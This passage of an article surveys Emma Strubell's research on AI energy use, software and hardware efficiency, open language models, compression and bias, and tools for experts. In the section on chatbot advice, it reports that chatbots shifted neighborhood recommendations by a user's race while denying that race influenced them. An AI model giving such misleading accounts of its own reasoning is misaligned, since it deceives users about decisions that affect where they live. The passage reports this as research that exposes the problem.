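Strubell now disagrees with Google mainly about future emissions from training. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* describes how better models, newer chips, efficient data centers and cleaner electricity could together cut the emissions from training a Transformer-quality model 747-fold in four years. Patterson and his co-authors predicted from improvements like these that total training emissions would soon level off and fall, and titled their 2022 paper *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. Strubell cites the paper for its data but considers the title unsupported, because the prediction leaves out how people respond when something becomes cheaper.

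The total energy for inference is the number of queries times the energy per query. Suppose a new model halves the energy per query. If people then make 50% more queries, total energy falls by only a quarter, so half of the expected saving is lost to the rebound effect. If they make three times as many queries as before, the total rises by 50%. Such a rise in total use is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

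In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni, Strubell and Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social and material effects, argued that the same could happen with AI. They criticized both sides of the environmental debate for concentrating on direct effects, such as the electricity used in data centers, and neglecting how AI changes behavior. In their view, efficiency alone cannot guarantee lower emissions, because the outcome also depends on business incentives, regulation and social norms. They showed that a rebound is possible, but not how large it is for AI.

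Google's own figures give the worry some support. Machine learning stayed at 10% to 15% of Google's energy use for three years, while the company's total use rose every year. Unless machine learning's share declined within that range, its energy use also rose each year despite the efficiency gains.

The best evidence on the other side is from 2010 to 2018, when the computing done in the world's data centers grew by 550% but their energy use grew by only about 6%, according to research that Patterson and colleagues cite. Efficiency nearly kept pace with use. Patterson and colleagues also acknowledged that cheaper training could lead more people to train models, but thought this "a better risk than to continue using inefficient models". This is a good argument against giving up on efficiency, but Strubell, who has spent much of their career on it, does not want to give it up. It is also hard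 to show that efficiency caused the recent growth in energy use, since demand would have risen anyway as the models became more useful.

Strubell accepts the evidence from the 2010s but thinks the trend has ended. *AI's Energy Impact Is Still Small*, an opinion article in *MIT Technology Review* (Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan, 2025), pointed out that data centers' share of US electricity demand had risen from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4%. This rise shows that efficiency no longer offsets growth, which makes Google's forecast doubtful but does not prove a Jevons effect.

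In the article, Samaras and his co-authors, all at Carnegie Mellon, expected electric vehicles to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand over the next decade, and AI and data centers for 22%. Some commentators are less concerned about AI's electricity use. Andy Masley, an independent researcher, told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that he knew of no major researcher who had found one person's chatbot use worth worrying about. That is compatible with Strubell's position, which concerns the total and its effect on local grids. In Virginia, for example, data centers already used about a quarter of the electricity.

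*Business Insider* was probably right to describe Strubell as a supporter of progress in AI, and Strubell has not called for an end to its development. The 2025 article assumes further growth and proposes a "Grid New Deal", in which public and private money would rebuild the electricity system. Data centers that supply their own clean power and pay for local grid upgrades could get faster connections, and incentives would encourage operators to publish their energy use.

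## Research at Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute

SLAB, Strubell's research group at Carnegie Mellon, describes its purpose as democratizing AI. Its members want everyone, including people with little money or computing power, to be able to shape language technology and its uses. They also want the field to work on a broad range of real problems, not only those with the most commercial potential. Strubell and their collaborators study why models run slowly, help release models openly, test how compression affects a model's biases, and build tools with experts in other fields.

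### Speed in practice

The number of calculations a model needs is a poor guide to its energy use. *The Framework Tax* (2023) found that this number can also be a poor guide to how long the model takes to run. Jared Fernandez led the study, with Jacob Kahn of FAIR and Clara Na, Yonatan Bisk and Strubell of Carnegie Mellon.

The cause is the software. Researchers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs on the CPU and sends the GPU one operation at a time. Sending a small operation takes about as long as sending a large one, so if the operations are small, the GPU finishes each one before the next arrives and sits idle in between.

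Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 100 operations, and that each takes the processor 0.1 milliseconds to send and the GPU 0.04 milliseconds to carry out. The run takes about 10 milliseconds, almost all of it spent sending. Halving or doubling the GPU's work would barely change that time. But if a programmer merges the operations in pairs, the processor has only 50 to send, and the run takes about 5 milliseconds.

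The team's measurements of BERT in PyTorch show the same effect:

| Input | Width of the model's layers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One text of 128 tokens | Standard | 13.6 ms |
| Four texts of 128 tokens | Standard | 13.4 ms |
| One text of 512 tokens | Standard | 13.4 ms |
| One text of 128 tokens | Double | 13.4 ms |

Each of the last three runs needs roughly four times as much calculation as the first, or more, yet none takes longer.

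This can make an "efficient" design slower than the one it replaces. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input by averaging neighboring positions every few layers, needs 42% fewer calculations than BERT for similar accuracy and trains faster. But the averaging steps are extra operations to send, so it was slower than BERT in use. BERT also ran more slowly on NVIDIA's A100 than on the older V100 when processing one text at a time, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high.

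Software that merges operations before the model runs is a partial remedy. One such program, ONNX Runtime, gave an average speedup of 71% over PyTorch on single inputs. The difference mostly disappears when the GPU processes more than 16 texts together, because it then has enough work to stay busy. The tax also matters less for wider models, which give the GPU more to do in each operation. It is therefore mainly a problem for small models that handle one request at a time, such as those used for autocomplete or speech recognition on a device.

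In large training runs, GPUs also lose time waiting for each other. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured this loss on up to 2,048 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They used a common training method in which each GPU processes its own texts but stores only a slice of the model, so it has to collect the missing slices from the other GPUs to compute a layer. Adding GPUs slows this exchange but doesn't change the amount of calculation on each GPU. The exchange can run in the background with up to about 128 GPUs, but beyond that the GPUs have to wait for it.

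When the number of GPUs increased from 128 to 2,048, each GPU processed 37% fewer words per second but drew only 6% less power, 620 watts instead of 658. Sixteen times as many GPUs therefore processed only about ten times as many words per second, and used about 50% more electricity per word.

Much of this loss is avoidable. Splitting each layer's calculation across small groups of GPUs raised the speed at 2,048 GPUs by 53%, while using about 30 more watts per GPU. But the team found diminishing returns even with the best arrangement. When they spread a fixed amount of work over 256 GPUs instead of 16, the GPUs went from 40% of their peak speed to less than 15%. The work finishes sooner but uses more electricity, a tradeoff that a company in a hurry may still find worthwhile.

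### Open language models

Companies that develop leading language models usually keep the training data and code secret. Some publish the trained parameters, which lets others run and adapt the model but not study how training shaped it. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released the parameters of OLMo, an Allen Institute language model, together with its training data and the code for training and testing it.

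The data come from Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens of English text. It includes web pages, scientific papers, computer code, public-domain books, social media posts and encyclopedia articles. The Dolma team also published the software it used to prepare the text.

Researchers need the training data to explain what a model does. If a model answers an exam question correctly, for example, it may have worked out the answer or memorized it. A researcher who has the data can search it for the question. The same kind of search can help find the source of a false claim or a stereotype in the model's output.

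The series continued with *OLMoE* (2024), a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *OLMoE* thanks Strubell in its acknowledgments. Two smaller studies from 2024 show Strubell's own interest in training data more clearly than these large team projects do.

Li Lucy led the first, with Strubell and five others. Before training a model, developers filter out web pages that seem low in quality or are not in English. The team collected 10.3 million descriptions that website creators had written about themselves, identified the creators' interests, social roles and locations where possible, and tested whose pages ten such filters removed. Some quality filters in effect selected for certain topics, and language filters missed English pages from some parts of the world, so a filter that looks neutral can change whose writing a model learns from.

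In the other study, Clara Na, Strubell and colleagues looked for a way to choose training data with less computation. Ten sources of text can be combined in 1,023 ways, and training a separate model on each combination would take far too much computation. They instead trained one model per source and averaged the parameters of the models for the sources in a given combination. The averaged model's performance in predicting a test text correlated strongly with that of a model trained on the whole combination. In this example, ten training runs could therefore replace 1,023. The experiments continued the training of existing models, so they do not show that the method works for models trained from scratch.

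### Compression and bias

Compression makes a trained model smaller or reduces the computation it needs, for example by removing parameters or storing them less precisely. In 2022, Na, Sanket Vaibhav Mehta and Strubell made BERT easier to compress with little or no loss of accuracy by training it toward parameter values where small changes barely affect its errors.

*Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) tested how distillation, a compression method in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", affects social bias. Marius Hessenthaler of the University of Mannheim led the study, and Strubell, Dirk Hovy and Anne Lauscher were the other authors.

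The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One test of bias might pair "The physician bought a car" with "The woman bought a car". The right answer is neutral, because the first sentence does not give the physician's gender. A model that answers otherwise is probably relying on a stereotype. The team used almost two million such pairs, along with tests of the associations between words.

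Students with six to twelve layers were often more biased than their twelve-layer teachers. On most tests, bias was highest at four layers. Students with fewer than four layers were mostly less biased, but much less accurate. The team suggested that weaker models rely more on biases in their training data. That does not fully explain the results, because the twelve-layer students were as large as their teachers and about as accurate. The students in this experiment started from random parameters, without BERT's pretraining, which may have affected their bias as much as their size did.

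Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, got a more favorable result. They mainly studied quantization, in this case storing each parameter with 8 bits instead of 32. One of their tests offers a model pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which fits a stereotype. A score of 50 means that the model prefers the stereotype half the time, which the test counts as unbiased:

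| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| BERT, quantized | 57.3 | 62.1 | 46.7 |
| BERT, distilled | 51.2 | 47.0 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa | 60.2 | 63.6 | 61.0 |
| RoBERTa, quantized | 53.6 | 58.5 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa, distilled | 52.9 | 60.1 | 63.8 |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained longer and on more text. Quantization and distillation both moved most scores closer to 50. The distillation result seems to contradict the 2022 study.

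Both results can be right, because the studies tested different things. Gonçalves and Strubell used ready-made distilled models and measured which sentences the models preferred. Hessenthaler and colleagues trained student models for a specific task and measured both word associations and errors on that task. A score near 50 is also ambiguous, since a model choosing at random would get the same score. On another test, distillation greatly reduced bias but made the models much worse at telling sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. Quantization preserved more of this ability, so Gonçalves and Strubell considered it the better trade-off.

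Later research suggests that quantization is useful for saving memory but is not a dependable way to reduce bias. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues tested newer models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Quantization again tended to even out the models' preferences between sentences, but it slightly increased stereotypes in the answers they wrote, and those answers matter more to users than the hidden preferences. This increase in stereotypes was largest with severe compression. On questions whose text did not contain the answer, one Llama model's bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0 when the team stored its parameters with about 3 bits each.

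Strubell has also studied bias in chatbots' advice. For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Anjali Kantharuban, Jeremiah Milbauer, Strubell and two others sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven commercial and open models, asking for universities to apply to or neighborhoods to live in. They stated the user's race in some requests, hinted at it in others through dialect or a detail such as volunteer work, and gave no sign of it in the rest.

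For each answer, the team used US government statistics to calculate the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places. If a chatbot recommends three neighborhoods that are 10%, 20% and 60% Black, the average is 30%. They then asked the chatbot whether race had influenced its answer. These are the averages for Black users who asked about neighborhoods:

| Model | Race not revealed | Revealed, influence denied | Revealed, influence admitted |
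|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The chatbots' recommendations differed between users who had revealed their race and those who had not, even when the chatbots denied that race had played a part. The differences were modest, but they concerned where people live and study. Mentioning something associated with a racial group had a consistent effect, while dialect alone had little.

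Kantharuban and colleagues object to chatbots guessing a user's race from hints and then giving a misleading account of the result. They do not object to chatbots suggesting historically Black colleges to a Black student who mentions their race, and who may well want to hear about them. Leaving race out does not fully solve the problem, because the default recommendations were close to those for White users. The models are all from 2024 or earlier, so these effects may differ in size in today's chatbots.

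### Working with experts

For *Beyond Text* (2025), Sireesh Gururaja, Nupoor Gandhi, Milbauer and Strubell interviewed 16 experts about how they find and use documents. Ten worked in materials science and six in law or policy. The interviews took place in 2024 and typically lasted just under an hour.

Many language tools treat a document as a container of facts and split it into passages for a model to process. The experts also wanted to know where a document came from, how it related to others and whether they could trust it. One said that searching for a needle in a haystack was not enough: "we're interested in understanding the haystack." The experts extracted details from single documents only after they understood the field or collection as a whole.

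The participants' methods varied greatly, even within a field. Materials scientists often relied on tables and charts, and some used typewritten reports from the 1950s to the 1970s that computers read poorly. Most participants who used chatbots used them for writing or programming rather than for research in documents. The team recruited its own collaborators and people they recommended, so the interviews are better evidence of what experts may need than of how common each need is. Chatbots have also improved considerably since 2024.

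The same interviews shaped *Collage* (2024), a tool that Gururaja and Yueheng Zhang built with Strubell and several materials scientists at Carnegie Mellon. A user uploads a scientific paper as a PDF, and Collage shows the page beside the information that different models extract from it. The user can also inspect each intermediate step to find the source of an error. If a temperature is missing from the results, for instance, the cause may be a misread scan, a badly parsed table or the model itself, and each needs a different fix. Scientists can also use the tool to compare specialized models and commercial chatbots without writing code.

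Experts' limited time is another obstacle, because a model often needs labeled examples from a new field. *Annotating Mentions Alone Enables Efficient Domain Adaptation for Coreference Resolution* (Gandhi, Field and Strubell, 2022) presents a better way to use that time. Coreference resolution means working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. In "The nurse called Ms. Lopez after she missed her appointment", a person labeling the text would normally mark the mentions, such as "Ms. Lopez" and "she", and then link those that belong together.

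Marking mentions without linking them is nearly twice as fast as doing both. Marking is also the more useful step, because a model trained on other text is worse at recognizing mentions in a new field than at linking them. The team therefore trained the model to find mentions in the new texts and relied on its earlier training for linking. For the same annotation time, this improved average F1 by 7% to 14% in tests that included medical and child welfare notes. Saving annotation time matters for such records because few people have both the permission and the knowledge to label them.

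In 2024, Gandhi, the policy researcher Tom Corringham and Strubell tried to use existing tools to extract policies from the climate action plans of California cities and counties. They had trouble at several stages, from converting the documents into usable text to handling information spread across a long plan.

In an earlier study, *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Amanda Bertsch, Na, Strubell and other co-authors interviewed 26 NLP researchers of different ages, specialties and institutions. They also analyzed citations, authorship and wording in the field's papers over time. The interviewees described patterns that recur as methods rise and fall, but saw no precedent for recent changes in shared software and in how the field uses benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Those changes directly affect SLAB's aims. Shared software lets a small group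 build on other people's work, but it also gives its makers more influence over what is easy to try.
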